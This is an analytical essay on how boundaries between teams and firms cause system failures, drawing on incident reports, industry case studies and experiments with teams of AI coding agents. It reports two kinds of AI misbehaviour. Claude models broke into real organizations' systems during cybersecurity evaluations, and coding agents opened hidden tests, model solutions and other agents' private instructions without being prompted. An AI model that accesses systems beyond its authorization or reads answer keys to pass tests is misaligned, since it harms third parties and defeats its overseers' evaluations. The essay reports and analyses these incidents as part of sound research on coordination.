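| Estimate after the loss, with the units corrected | 57 km |

The two organizations had a written convention and exchanged e-mails throughout the flight, but no one checked that the file followed the specification. JPL was responsible for managing the project and for its systems engineering. But the JPL project that took over the orbiter at launch had no systems engineers and no mission assurance manager, who could have made this check. The board found no sign that anyone had tested the software from end to end. The navigators had also inherited their plan from another team and, in the board's words, "did not show ownership of the plan".

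Tom Gavin, to whom all JPL project managers reported, declined to blame Lockheed Martin and called the orbiter's loss "an end-to-end process problem" (*Metric mishap caused loss of NASA orbiter*). The mission as a whole therefore had a formal owner, but that owner had not assigned anyone to check this interface.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and software to other companies. On October 19 and 20, 2025, many of its services in Northern Virginia failed or worked badly for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* places the original fault inside a single service, which makes the outage a less obvious example of a failure between teams, even though it spread through services built by many teams.

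That service was DynamoDB, a database. Other programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. One DynamoDB program regularly writes a plan listing the addresses to publish, and three copies of a second program put the plans into effect. That night, one copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but then fell far behind. By the time it acted, another copy had installed a much newer plan. The slow copy overwrote that plan with its old one, and the other copy then deleted the old plan as out of date, which left DynamoDB with no published address.

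In *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Kazuya published an automatic transcript of a talk in which Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, discussed the outage. Howard said that one subteam was responsible for the faulty system and that AWS's separate DNS service had behaved normally. He said the original design had been correct, but the code had drifted from it over time. On this account, the fault arose from what one team didn't know about its own part of the system rather than from a misunderstanding between teams.

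The trouble did spread through connections between services. EC2, which rents out virtual servers, used DynamoDB when checking on its physical machines. DynamoDB was working again by 2:25 a.m., but EC2 did not recover by itself. Its engineers had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this, and EC2 was not fully back to normal until 1:50 p.m.

Two other services relied on assumptions that failed that night. A service that distributes network traffic began using newly launched servers before their network connections were ready, and its health checks then sometimes marked working equipment as faulty. The customer support site could bypass a system holding account data if that system didn't respond, but this time the system responded with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

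These faults resemble the shop's unwritten rule about sales tax. One program may treat a server as ready once it has launched, while another needs it to be reachable. But AWS's report describes what the services did, not what their teams knew, so it does not show that anyone was unaware of these dependencies. The main dependency was certainly known, since AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*, about an earlier outage, had already described trouble in other services that depended on DynamoDB.

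The report on the 2025 outage also does not name anyone responsible for how the services behave together. It lists planned repairs to DynamoDB, EC2 and the traffic service, and AWS promises to look for further improvements across all services. Somebody at AWS may well have that responsibility, so the omission is not evidence that nobody does.

### A test environment connected to the internet

Another case is closer to a failure between teams. The AI company Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can break into computer systems, normally using made-up targets on an isolated network. Another company, Irregular, built some of these test environments. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during such tests.

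Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and adds that neither company knew the machines were misconfigured. The instructions depended on network isolation that one company assumed and the other had not provided.

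The report does not explain the misunderstanding. Irregular may have thought that Anthropic wanted internet access, or each company may have expected the other to block it. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave the cause as "a misconfiguration inside a third-party evaluation environment" and did not mention a misunderstanding. Both descriptions can be true, but the second puts the fault on Irregular's side.

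Anthropic writes that either company could have caught the problem by reviewing the test records more thoroughly, and that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped. It is now approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", so the interface now has an owner. This also suggests that neither company had a clear duty to confirm that the environment was sealed before the incidents, although Anthropic does not say so directly.

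### Hindsight

People who read an incident report already know the outcome, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The orbiter's navigators had three ways of calculating its path, and one of them consistently put it closer to Mars than the others. The board also noted that JPL's navigation had worked well for 30 years, and it did not report how many similar discrepancies on other missions had been harmless, so this one may have been a less decisive warning than it now seems.

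The review of a telephone outage in Australia shows how far hindsight can shape a report. On September 18, 2025, about three quarters of emergency calls from several states and territories failed on the Optus network for almost 14 hours. Optus's contractor Nokia had taken a firewall out of service for an upgrade without rerouting emergency calls. According to RNZ (2025), an independent review that Optus commissioned found that Optus had given Nokia incorrect instructions and that Nokia had chosen the wrong method. The review listed at least ten mistakes and blamed a lack of care and discipline.

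Lorin Hochstein's blog post *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) criticizes the review for barely examining why these choices seemed sensible at the time. Three Nokia engineers had approved the procedure. The engineer on duty had doubts about it and isolated the firewall as a precaution, but followed it. Alerts went off at both Optus and Nokia, but Nokia's staff assumed that the upgrade had set off a false alarm. The post does not report how often upgrades cause false alarms, which a reader would need to know to judge whether that assumption was careless.

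An investigator who writes "the engineers failed to notice" has recorded that the engineers' beliefs differed from the facts, but has not explained why. Information might have stopped at a boundary between teams, the screen might have been hard to read, or everyone might have been tired.

### The boundaries that held

Incident reports leave out most of the occasions when nothing went wrong. Nokia had completed 15 of Optus's 18 firewall upgrades without trouble before the one that failed. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into real systems in six of them.

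Suppose the shop's programmers make 1,000 changes in a year and ten cause failures. Investigators find that five of the ten involved a misunderstanding between teams. If only 100 changes affected more than one team, those changes failed 5% of the time, compared with about 0.6% for the rest. But if 800 changes affected more than one team, the rates are about 0.6% for those and 2.5% for the rest. Investigators therefore can't tell from the ten reports alone whether changes that affect more than one team are riskier than other changes. The tests of socio-technical congruence avoid this problem because they also include files that did not fail.

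A test can run without an incident even if the boundary failed. Other tests at Anthropic may have had the same unintended internet connection without a model using it to attack anything. If so, counting incidents would understate how often the two companies' beliefs were wrong.

The choice of incidents to publish adds a further bias. AWS commits to a public report only when an outage has a broad and significant impact. Outages that spread from one service to others are more likely to qualify, so these reports will include many failures that cross team boundaries even if most failures stay within one team. Participants in the STELLA workshop chose their own incidents, and all three ended well. A second report by NASA's orbiter board partly corrected for this kind of bias by drawing lessons from some successful missions as well as failed ones.

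### Reports by the organization responsible

Most of these accounts come from organizations that criticism could harm. The orbiter board had no members from JPL, but all its members worked for NASA, and one of its consultants was a vice-president of Lockheed Martin Astronautics. The board still criticized both organizations' work in detail, which makes its findings more credible.

Companies can be vague about what caused an outage. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* points out that AWS did not explain why one copy of its program had slowed down, mentioning only "unusually high delays". Howard later acknowledged that this wording was too ambiguous and explained that the copy had repeatedly failed to get its turn to make changes.

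Anthropic's explanation changed in a more important way. In July, it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as their developers intend. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the company's own September assessment contradicted that view. The misconfiguration was still part of the explanation, since Anthropic confirmed that all four incidents then known had occurred in environments built by the same partner. But a reader relying on the July report would have given too much weight to the misunderstanding between the companies and too little to the models' behavior.

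SNAFUcatchers found that companies' internal reviews concentrate on technical details and seldom look into management, staffing or pressure to deliver. After a large loss, some reviews become little more than staged events. The lessons also become less useful each time they pass from one department or company to another, so the reviews are likely to be weakest on failures between teams.

### Knowledge that exists only in the group

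Even if no engineer understands a whole system, a group of them might. Logicians say that a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if the fact follows from its members' combined knowledge. In the shop, the catalogue team knows that the product pages ignore stock levels, and the delivery team knows that no lamps are left. The teams would need both facts to predict that a customer could order a lamp that would never be sent.

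The STELLA incidents support this reply to the claim that nobody understands such systems. The responders started with partial models of the system, then searched the logs, tested explanations and corrected their models. Experts joined in, sometimes without being asked, and technical leaders emerged quickly. The responders could communicate briefly because they knew what their colleagues knew. One participant said their collective skill was in updating their model of the system efficiently rather than in having a good one.

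The orbiter provides even clearer evidence. The navigators had seen the discrepancies, and the spacecraft engineers had access to the software that produced the file. On September 27, four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the engineers about the discrepancies, and the error came to light two days later. Together the two groups evidently knew enough to find it, but they had not combined their knowledge in the five months between April and the loss, when doing so could have saved the mission.

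Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for a similar length of time. The earliest was in April 2026, but the company began its review only on July 23, after its competitor OpenAI had disclosed a comparable case. It had found all three by the next day. Understanding a whole system includes being able to predict what it will do, and a group that combines its knowledge only after a failure has explained the failure without predicting it.

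In other cases, the group may not have had the knowledge at all. When EC2 failed to recover, AWS's engineers tried several remedies over almost two hours before they found one that worked. They seem to have learned how the system behaved in that state by experimenting on it. If so, a meeting of all the teams beforehand would not have produced the answer.

It is also unclear how reliably groups can piece together an understanding of a system under pressure. The workshop incidents were all successes, so they show only that skilled teams can sometimes do it. Bringing a newcomer up to date takes attention away from the repair. Working across companies is harder still. In the incident with the message queue, the provider never gave the engineers useful feedback on their support request.

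A group can also lose knowledge when its members move on. None of the navigators who had helped develop the orbiter stayed to fly it. Written reviews preserve some of the knowledge, but the workshop found that few people read old ones.

When a group has pooled enough knowledge to see a danger, someone must also be able to act on it. Shortly before the orbiter reached Mars, its operators discussed an emergency maneuver to raise its path. By then, the navigators' lowest estimate of its altitude at Mars had fallen to 110 km, less than half the planned altitude. But the team had not prepared the maneuver or agreed on when to use it, and the orbiter continued on its course.

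## Case studies of firms that lost or kept knowledge of the whole product

The orbiter's navigators assumed that their spacecraft would behave like an earlier one whose solar panels were arranged differently. Companies have lost their markets by making similar mistakes about their own products. Researchers who studied such companies over many years have tried to explain how knowledge of the whole product gets lost and why the people involved don't notice. They have also found companies that kept that knowledge.

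### Knowing the parts and knowing the arrangement

*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) distinguishes component knowledge, which is knowledge of a product's parts, from architectural knowledge, which is knowledge of how the parts fit and work together. A ceiling fan maker has component knowledge if its engineers can design a good motor and a good blade. It also needs architectural knowledge, such as how the motor and housing together determine how noisy the fan is. Henderson and Clark classify new products by which kind of knowledge each product makes obsolete.

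| Example | Principles behind the parts | Arrangement of the parts | Type of innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ceiling fan with a better blade | Same | Same | Incremental |
| A telephone with digital instead of analog dialing | New | Same | Modular |
| A portable fan instead of a ceiling fan | Same | New | Architectural |
| Central air conditioning instead of fans | New | New | Radical |

To a maker of ceiling fans, the portable fan is a less obvious threat than a radical innovation. Its small motor sits in the room next to the blade and affects the rest of the fan in new ways, but the product looks harmless because the company's engineers already understand motors, blades and controls.

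Architectural knowledge is easy to lose because companies keep it in their team structure and working habits. Once an industry settles on a standard design, firms stop comparing ways to arrange the parts and compete by improving the parts themselves. The fan company sets up a motor group and a blade group. The groups report to the same supervisor and meet weekly because somebody once learned that motors and blades affect each other. The control designers find that they need to know the motor's power but not what it is made of, so they stop asking about materials. Engineers who want a quieter fan look first at the motor and the housing because that has worked before.

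These habits save time because nobody has to work out the reasons for them again, but eventually everyone may forget the reasons. In the 1970s, engineers at one carmaker used their usual methods to design an engine hood in a new, stronger steel. In tests, the hood vibrated with the engine. The engineers then discovered that their methods had always worked for ordinary steel, although no one knew quite why.

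This adds to Conway's argument. If an organization's lines of communication match its product, they also store knowledge about it, and they keep directing people's attention after the product has changed. When the company starts making portable fans, the motor and blade groups will still meet every week, but they may be discussing the wrong things.

### Kasper, Canon and the gap

Henderson and Clark tested their idea on makers of photolithographic aligners. In computer chip manufacturing, an aligner positions a patterned mask over a silicon wafer and shines light through it to transfer the pattern. Over two years, the researchers interviewed more than 100 people and collected data on every development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986.

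In the first aligners, the mask touched the wafer, which could damage the mask or contaminate the wafer. Proximity aligners, introduced in 1973, avoided this by holding the mask a small distance away. Kasper Instruments, which then supplied about half the market for contact aligners, was the first to offer a machine that could work either way.

Contact and proximity aligners both had a mechanism for setting the gap between mask and wafer. In a contact aligner, it only separated them while the operator lined them up, so its precision hardly mattered. A proximity aligner needed it to hold the mask precisely parallel to the wafer, and at precisely the right distance, while the light was on. Its accuracy depended as much on how it fitted into the rest of the machine as on its own design. Kasper modified its old mechanism slightly and treated the new aligner as a routine addition to its range.

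Customers complained that Kasper's proximity aligner was inaccurate. Kasper blamed errors in the customers' own processing, which had been the main source of trouble with contact aligners. When Canon released a much better proximity aligner, a team at Kasper evaluated it by the criteria for contact aligners and called it "merely a copy" of Kasper's machine. The team did not notice the redesigned gap mechanism because it did not consider that part important. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

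Later leaders fared little better. The table gives shares of all sales up to 1986 for the three generations that followed the proximity aligner.

| Generation | New leader | Its share | Leader of the previous generation | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning aligner | Perkin-Elmer | 78% | Canon | 21% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA | 55% | Perkin-Elmer | 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon | 70% | GCA | 12% |

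GCA also at first called Nikon's machine a copy, and it could not catch up even after it recognized the threat. Its engineers worked in departments organized by component, and communication between departments followed the layout of the old machine. Nikon had changed how the optical system fitted into the rest of the aligner. Few GCA engineers were responsible for understanding such interactions, so the company improved its components without finding out why Nikon's machine was better.

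The history fits the theory well, partly because Henderson and Clark chose this industry for its several examples of established firms in trouble. A fair test would also include industries where firms survived a change in how their product's parts were arranged. Kasper had other problems too, including trouble with high-volume manufacturing and several changes of top management. Henderson and Clark also assumed that a firm's knowledge comes to mirror its product, without measuring whether it did. The two misjudgments at Kasper are stronger evidence than the market shares because they show what the engineers believed at the time and why.

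### Engine makers that bought in their parts

Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001), in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, studied the control systems of aircraft engines. They concluded that some companies should learn how the parts they buy from suppliers work, even though buying parts gives them less reason to do so. Deciding to buy a part, they argue, is different from deciding to give up knowledge of it. They give two reasons why firms "know more than they make", as their subtitle puts it. The technologies in a product improve at different speeds, so somebody has to deal with the resulting imbalances. The parts also affect each other in ways that nobody predicted.

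*Change, Coordination, and Capabilities* (Prencipe, 2004) compares three firms, called Company A, B and C, that make about 90% of the world's large jet engines. One of the two parts it examines is the external gearbox, which transmits power from the engine to equipment such as pumps and generators. The gearbox's technology had been stable for 20 years and engineers thought they understood its interface with the engine, so according to the textbook view it was an ideal part to buy from a supplier.

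In the early 1990s, the three firms developed much more powerful engines for the Boeing 777. Company A developed the gearbox with a supplier that shared the financial risk, and the two firms' engineers worked at the same site. Company B used a supplier in its own industrial group. Company C bought its gearboxes under an ordinary contract.

The gearboxes of Companies A and C failed in service. In 1997, two airlines grounded their Airbus A330s because bearings had seized, and another suspended transatlantic flights after detectors found debris from gearbox bearings. The engines were larger than any before them, and their size created effects that neither the engine makers nor the suppliers could manage. Company C's technical director said, "We kept outsourcing gearboxes, and we have lost the ability to integrate them!"

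Company A failed even though its engineers sat with the supplier's engineers, which gave it the organizational tie that the mirroring hypothesis calls for. A test of mirroring based on location would have shown a perfect match. But Company A had sharply reduced its own work on gearboxes, and its engineers apparently no longer knew enough for the contact to help.

The second part, the control system, changed from hydraulic and mechanical devices to digital electronics. Company C had always bought its controls from independent suppliers and knew little about electronics, so it recognized the change later than its rivals and had trouble fitting the new systems into its engines. It eventually caught up by building its own expertise and forming long-term research partnerships with universities, rather than by buying a supplier. It left specialists to make the hardware but wrote the core software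 that controls the engine.

Prencipe used patents to check what the firms knew, dividing a firm's share of the industry's patents in one field by its share of the industry's patents in all fields. A firm with 30% of the gearbox patents and 20% of all patents scores 1.5, which means it specializes in gearboxes more than its rivals do. Company C's score for gearboxes fell below 1 in the decade to 1996, Company A's stayed below 1, and Company B's rose. Company C's score for control systems rose sharply as the company built up its expertise in them.

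Together, the two parts suggest that knowledge mattered more than owning the supplier. The gearbox alone could not show this, because Company B had the knowledge and also owned the supplier. The evidence is still thin, since it covers only three firms, and for each part Prencipe interviewed staff at only one engine maker and its suppliers. Patents are also an incomplete measure of knowledge, because an engineer can understand a gearbox without inventing anything.

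Mukai (2014), in *Technological Change from Analog to Digital Aircraft Engine Control System*, disputes part of the explanation given by Brusoni and colleagues, who had linked a loosening of ties between engine makers and suppliers to the arrival of digital controls in the early 1980s. Mukai points out that electronics had entered the controls gradually before then. Mukai also argues that the claimed cause does not fit the pattern of improvement, in which engines improved markedly in the 1960s and 1970s, controls in the 1980s, and engines again in the 1990s. The objection concerns why the ties loosened, not whether engine makers need to understand the parts they buy.

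### Partial mirroring

Colfer and Baldwin use the term partial mirroring for dividing work to match the product's structure while the firm keeps knowledge beyond the work it does itself. Such a firm can buy a part and still specify it, test it and recognize when it no longer suits the rest of the product. Brusoni and Prencipe (2001), in *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks*, call these firms systems integrators when they also coordinate a network of suppliers.

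If the director of the online shop replaced the checkout team with an outside payment company, strict mirroring would leave the shop with nobody who understood payments. Under partial mirroring, the shop would keep an engineer who could not build a checkout alone but knew how one worked. That engineer would know to ask whether the payment company expected prices in euros or cents.

Fujitsu, like its competitors, bought many of its hard disk drive components from outside suppliers, but it kept researching both the components and the drive as a whole. When a new kind of magnetic head arrived, engineers could not simply swap it for the old one, because it changed how the parts of the drive worked together. According to research by Chesbrough and Kusunoki that Brusoni and Prencipe discuss, Fujitsu managed the change better than any other firm. Carmakers also keep engineers who understand the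 parts they buy, partly because noise and vibration at a given speed depend on the body, chassis, engine and drivetrain together, and suppliers who each know only one of these could deliver good parts that work badly together.

Brusoni and Prencipe don't recommend this for every product. A company that assembles personal computers can combine standard parts without understanding their insides, as long as the technologies are stable and the parts interact predictably. When technologies change fast and interact unpredictably, as in mobile phone systems, one firm may have to do most of the work itself. Systems integrators are useful when the technologies either change fast or interact unpredictably, but not both. This advice is hard to apply because managers have to judge in advance how predictable the interactions are, as the engine makers did when they judged the gearbox to be safe.

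Partial mirroring is also expensive, since a firm pays people to understand things it doesn't make. Engine makers dealt with the cost by varying their involvement. They might only write the requirements for the control system in one engine program, then do most of the development themselves in the next to keep the ability.

### Putting software back together

Software firms find out what they have missed whenever they assemble the parts, so they seldom have to wait for a new generation of product. Grinter (1998), in *Recomposition*, studied this assembly work at three companies under invented names. Tool Corp. had fewer than 20 developers and about a million lines of code. Computer Corp. had 700 developers and about ten million lines. Flow Corp. employed more than 1,000 people, and Grinter interviewed members of one group there.

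According to research that Grinter cites, developers spent more than half their time communicating, even though the modular division that Parnas recommended was in wide use. They could not learn everything they needed to know from the original division of the work, because requirements changed, people moved, and new code had to fit around old code.

Some dependencies were hard to see in the code because one module might rely on another's behavior while the program was running, with little written evidence of the link. Timing caused other gaps. To adapt a product to a new kind of computer, developers copied the whole system and worked on the copy while their colleagues kept changing the original. Merging too early could break the product because the new work was still unstable, but if the developers waited too long, their code relied on behavior that the original no longer had. To decide when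 to merge, they had to ask someone who knew the current state of the whole system, and no plan listed who that was.

At all three companies, each large section of the software had a build manager, who was responsible for assembling it into a working version, or build. The build manager had to know which changes were under way, in what order to process the pieces, and how the section produced its results. Knowing how the section produced its results was most useful when a build failed and the manager had to find the cause. In small teams a developer did this job alongside other work, while some large sections at Computer Corp. had full-time staff for it. A separate group at Computer Corp. combined the sections and tested whether they worked together.

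*Splitting the Organization and Integrating the Code* (James Herbsleb and Rebecca Grinter, 1999) is a case study of a project at the telecommunications company Lucent whose teams worked at sites in different countries. Integration was the hardest part. The teams' specifications and plans could not cover every detail or problem. People at a single site fill such gaps through casual conversation, but those conversations rarely happened between distant sites.

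Both studies are old, and programmers now assemble and test software automatically many times a day. Automation reveals a conflict sooner, but only if someone has thought to test for it. For example, an automatic test of the shop's checkout will pass if the test's author also believes that prices are in euros.

### Rearranging teams to change the software

Managers who accept Conway's law can try to use it by first deciding what design they want and then arranging the teams to match, expecting the software to follow. This is called the inverse Conway maneuver, and consultants at Thoughtworks, where Lewis and Fowler worked, helped to popularize it. If the shop's director wants a checkout that programmers can release separately, the director gives it to a team that works on nothing else. That team can no longer settle everything with a colleague at the next desk, so it has a reason to agree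 on a clear interface and keep to it.

Advocates report that the technique works, but they rely largely on their own and their clients' experience, which has the same weakness as Conway's anecdotes. Independent research on related questions suggests that it can go wrong if the teams change but the design does not. Grinter discusses a project, studied by Olson and Teasley, in which teams in the United States and France gradually separated their work, and succeeded as the design evolved to need less coordination. Grinter warns that teams who separate while their code remains closely connected may save time at first but will lose it when they combine the code.

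In the 1990s and early 2000s, Ford moved the design and testing of whole sections of its cars to suppliers, hoping for lower labor costs and faster innovation. According to Colfer and Baldwin, who draw on research by John Paul MacDuffie, the attempt failed because the sections still depended on each other in ways that nobody had worked out. Hyundai moved more slowly, resolving these dependencies as it went, and appeared to be succeeding. A new boundary between teams helps only if somebody already understands the dependencies that cross it, so a company that has lost its architectural knowledge is badly placed to draw one.

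A related approach is to limit how much any one team has to know. In *Team Topologies* (2019), a book for managers, Matthew Skelton and Manuel Pais advise companies to give a team no more software than its members can handle mentally, and to have platform teams supply common tools that other teams can use without learning how they work. The book's evidence comes mainly from company case studies.

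Grinter found an earlier version of this at Computer Corp., where many teams depended on the same central pieces of code. A shared resources group kept these pieces in one place and set standard ways of using them. Teams then no longer had to ask each other individually, and they didn't end up working with different versions of the same code. Owners of code that the group didn't cover sometimes sent out a general message, hoping that whoever depended on them would reply. When an owner left, the connection to the people who depended on that code was lost.

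Uber, the ride-hailing company, applied the idea on a larger scale. Its engineers reported in 2020 that they had sorted about 2,200 microservices into 70 groups called domains. Each domain has a gateway, a common entry point for requests from other domains. A programmer who needs something from another domain only has to learn its gateway, and the team behind the gateway can rearrange its services without telling everyone. The engineers said the change made it quicker to learn the system and add features.

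A rough calculation shows why that is plausible. The 2,200 services form about 2.4 million possible pairs, while the 70 domains form only 2,415. Each domain has about 31 services, so there are another 33,000 or so pairs within domains, where one group of teams can look after them. The actual reduction in pairs is much smaller, since most services never call each other.

The people who carried out Uber's change also reported its results, which do not separate the effect of the domains from that of the company's other changes. A gateway also doesn't remove a dependency. If the shop put its catalogue behind a gateway and then started sending prices in cents, the checkout would still overcharge customers. Because programmers can use a gateway without learning what lies behind it, fewer people may be able to trace such an error from end to end. Henderson and Clark's fan designers saved effort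 in the same way when they stopped asking about the motor's materials, which worked well until the fan changed.

### What an owner of the whole needs

These cases suggest that someone responsible for a whole product needs enough technical knowledge to question the specialists. Company A's engineers had every opportunity to talk to their gearbox supplier and still missed the problem. The responsible person does not need to be able to build every part, as Company C showed with its control systems, but does need to keep their knowledge up to date, which may mean occasionally doing some of the detailed work. For a large system, a group probably needs to share this responsibility.

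Knowledge soon goes out of date unless the owner also has access to information from every part of the organization, including information that nobody there considers important. Kasper misread its customers' complaints because its engineers already had an explanation. A build manager has better evidence, since a failed build is hard to explain away. An owner of the shop could get similar evidence by placing test orders every day and following each one to the warehouse, without relying on the three teams' reports about their own parts.

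The cases contain less direct evidence about authority, but some comes from the construction industry in the United States. Separate firms there each handle one part of a building, an arrangement that mirrors current building practice. Colfer and Baldwin cite research by Sheffer and Levitt in which the industry was unable to adopt improvements that required several firms to change at once. Each firm could change only its own part, not the connections between parts. An engine maker can change those connections because it writes the requirements that its suppliers have to meet.

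Companies often split knowledge of a system, responsibility for it and authority to change it among different people. Grinter's build managers knew how the pieces fitted together, but their job was to assemble other people's code, not to decide how it should connect. Facebook's system for recommending owners could identify the person who knew a file best, but that person still had to agree to take responsibility for it. In the shop, an engineer who works out why customers can buy lamps that aren't in stock may need all three teams to change their parts. The problem will continue unless that engineer can require the changes or quickly reach someone who will.

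## Controlled experiments with teams of AI agents

Kasper, GCA, the engine makers and nearly every other organization in the studies so far chose their own structures or drifted into them. A company's structure depends on its history, managers and product, and any of these might be the real reason its designs succeed or fail. To isolate the effect of structure, a researcher would have to assign structures at random to many similar companies and have them all build the same thing. No company would agree to this, and a single trial could take years.

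Laboratory studies with people are possible but small. In *Object Salience in the Division of Labor*, Raveendran, Puranam and Warglien (2016) studied how people divide an unfamiliar task among themselves and found that they tended to give each person an object to build rather than an activity to perform. In the online shop, one person would build the catalogue and another the checkout, instead of one designing both and another programming both. Conway's argument starts from this division of work, but the study does not show whether the division then shapes the product.

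Teams of AI coding agents allow much larger experiments. A coding agent is a language model that can read and write files, run programs and exchange messages with other agents. Researchers can give copies of one model the same job under different team structures, repeat each arrangement many times and log every message.

Agents are imperfect stand-ins for employees. They have no careers or budgets to protect, and Conway thought such motives led managers to hire too many people. Copies of one model also share tendencies, so they may agree more easily than people do, or all overlook the same problem.

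### Two tasks and 1,902 runs

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded 1,902 runs in which agents wrote small programs. Every agent was a copy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. A run succeeded only if the finished program passed every test in a fixed set.

The experiments used two main tasks. In the distributed task, the team had to write one function that processes a list of orders. The researchers split its specification into four pieces, covering the format of the result, the rules for a valid order, the discounts and the sorting. No agent in a team received the whole specification or knew who held the rest.

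In the chained task, the program was a series of steps, each using the output of the step before. Each agent knew exactly what its own steps should take in and produce. It knew which step came just before its own, but not what the other steps did.

The researchers varied three features of the team:

- **Size.** Teams had one, two, four or eight agents, and up to 16 on longer chains.
- **Leadership.** In some teams, one agent's instructions named it the coordinator. The other teams were flat, with all agents equal.
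- **Files.** Some teams could share notes in files if they wished. Others had to put all shared information in files, or could write no file except the finished program.

In some runs, the researchers also planted a disagreement by giving two agents contradictory rules, for example about whether an order for zero items is valid. Most arrangements had ten runs at a time. In every arrangement, any agent could message any other.

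### Who talked to whom

The two tasks produced very different communication networks. The table shows how many lasting partners the average agent had in flat teams that could use files freely. Two agents count as lasting partners if either sent the other at least two messages.

| Agents in the team | Most partners possible | Distributed task | Chained task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
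| 4 | 3 | 2.92 | 1.57 |
| 8 | 7 | 5.47 | 2.99 |
| 16 (longer chain) | 15 | not tested | 0.28 |

Almost all the agents talked to each other in the distributed task, while most pairs in the chained task had no lasting contact. In a line of four agents who talk only to their neighbors, each agent would have an average of 1.5 contacts, close to the 1.57 in the table. But the networks contained triangles, which such a line cannot, so some links must have skipped a neighbor.

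This supports Thompson's view that technical dependencies shape the organization. Agents with the same model and tools formed a dense network for one job and a sparse one for another. But the instructions may explain part of the difference, since agents in the chained task knew which step came before theirs, while those in the distributed task did not know whom to ask.

The result does not refute Conway, because the experiment left out a condition his argument needs. He assumed that organizations do not freely rearrange who talks to whom, but these agents could contact anyone. The researchers had also divided the program into parts beforehand, so the agents' conversations had little chance to change the design. To test whether communication shapes design, as Conway argued, researchers could forbid some pairs of agents to communicate, let each team choose its own design, and check whether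 the finished programs lacked interfaces between those agents' parts.

Conway expected the communication burden to grow with the number of possible pairs. In one set of runs on the distributed task, teams of two, four and eight agents sent an average of 6.1, 28.5 and 71.3 messages. This total grew more slowly than the number of pairs, because each agent sent each colleague about three messages in the smallest teams and 1.3 in the largest. Much of the growth came from agents messaging each other for the first time early in the run.

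On a 16-step chain, teams of eight and teams of 16 both sent about 47 messages, because the larger teams mostly messaged everyone at once. A message to the whole team counts once in this total, although 15 agents may have to read it.

Extra agents added many messages. The specification in the distributed task was split into only four pieces, so four agents in an eight-agent team held none of it. Those four sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything.

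Written records could replace some of the conversation. When eight-agent teams had to share everything through files, they produced about 42% fewer tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) on the distributed task. On the chained task, the same rule increased token output by about 10%, because those teams were already passing their work along in files.

The measurements also varied a good deal by chance. Destefanis and Aste ran the flat teams twice with identical instructions. For one arrangement of the distributed task, the teams averaged 31.4 messages in one run and 2.0 in the other. Someone who studies a company usually sees it only once, so they can't tell how much of its communication would have been different on another try.

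### The rounding convention

The clearest failure came from an eight-step chain that calculates invoices. Step 7's instructions were to calculate the tax and pass it on without rounding. Step 8's instructions were to prepare the finished invoice and round every figure once, at the end.

Suppose an invoice lists three items, each with 20.4 cents of tax. Rounding the 61.2-cent total gives 61 cents, but rounding each item first gives 60. The tests required an exact match, so a one-cent error would be enough to fail.

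| Agents | Steps per agent | Who handled steps 7 and 8 | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | One agent | 9 of 10 |
| 4 | 2 | One agent | 9 of 10 |
| 8 | 1 | Two agents | 0 of 10 |

All ten failures at eight agents came from the rounding between steps 7 and 8. If team size made no difference, a gap as large as nine successes against none would occur about once in 8,400 such comparisons.

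The agents did discuss rounding in all ten runs, and the eight-agent teams sent more messages than the four-agent teams. These teams could have received the maximum score on a measure such as socio-technical congruence, which records whether people who need to coordinate have done so.

Destefanis and Aste reasonably conclude that every interface needs an owner. But giving the two steps to different agents meant that no agent was responsible for both any more, and none had both sets of instructions. The failure may therefore have been due to missing knowledge as much as to missing responsibility. Researchers could separate these causes by showing one agent both sets of instructions while leaving it in charge of only one step.

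It is also a single interface in a single task. Ten runs show that the failure was reliable under those conditions, but they are little evidence of how often other interfaces would fail in the same way. On the 16-step chain, every run with 16 agents succeeded even though each agent again had only one step, so dividing a chain completely does not always break it. The outcome probably depends on whether agents on both sides of a boundary have to share a convention and how easily they can misunderstand it.

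### Naming a coordinator

Adding a coordinator, which might have made up for a missing owner, did not clearly improve the teams' results. Destefanis and Aste expected a coordinator to help most when two agents held contradictory rules and somebody had to choose between them. On the distributed task with free use of files, four-agent teams with a coordinator succeeded in 8 of 10 such runs, compared with 12 of 20 for flat teams. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the coordinator gave eight-agent teams no advantage either. Messages did not go mainly through the coordinator in teams of either size.

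In the main runs, the researchers had left the hidden tests and a model solution where agents could reach them, which could have distorted this comparison. Agents opened the tests in 234 runs and the solution in 77, without being prompted to. The researchers then repeated the key comparisons in 244 runs, with dummy files in place of the real ones. When given contradictory rules, flat teams succeeded in 69 of 91 runs and teams with a coordinator in 69 of 93.

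Agents still opened the dummy test file in 80% of the repeated runs, and in 66% an agent opened the file that would have held another agent's private instructions. The repeat did not include the invoice task. But if any agents read the answers in that task, success should have been easier, so this can't explain why all ten eight-agent teams failed.

The researchers created a coordinator in this experiment by adding a sentence to one agent's instructions. They did not tell the other agents, so those agents had no reason to obey the coordinator, who lacked an owner's authority. The result counts against managers appointing someone "responsible for integration" and changing nothing else, but it does not show that a coordinator with real power would be useless.

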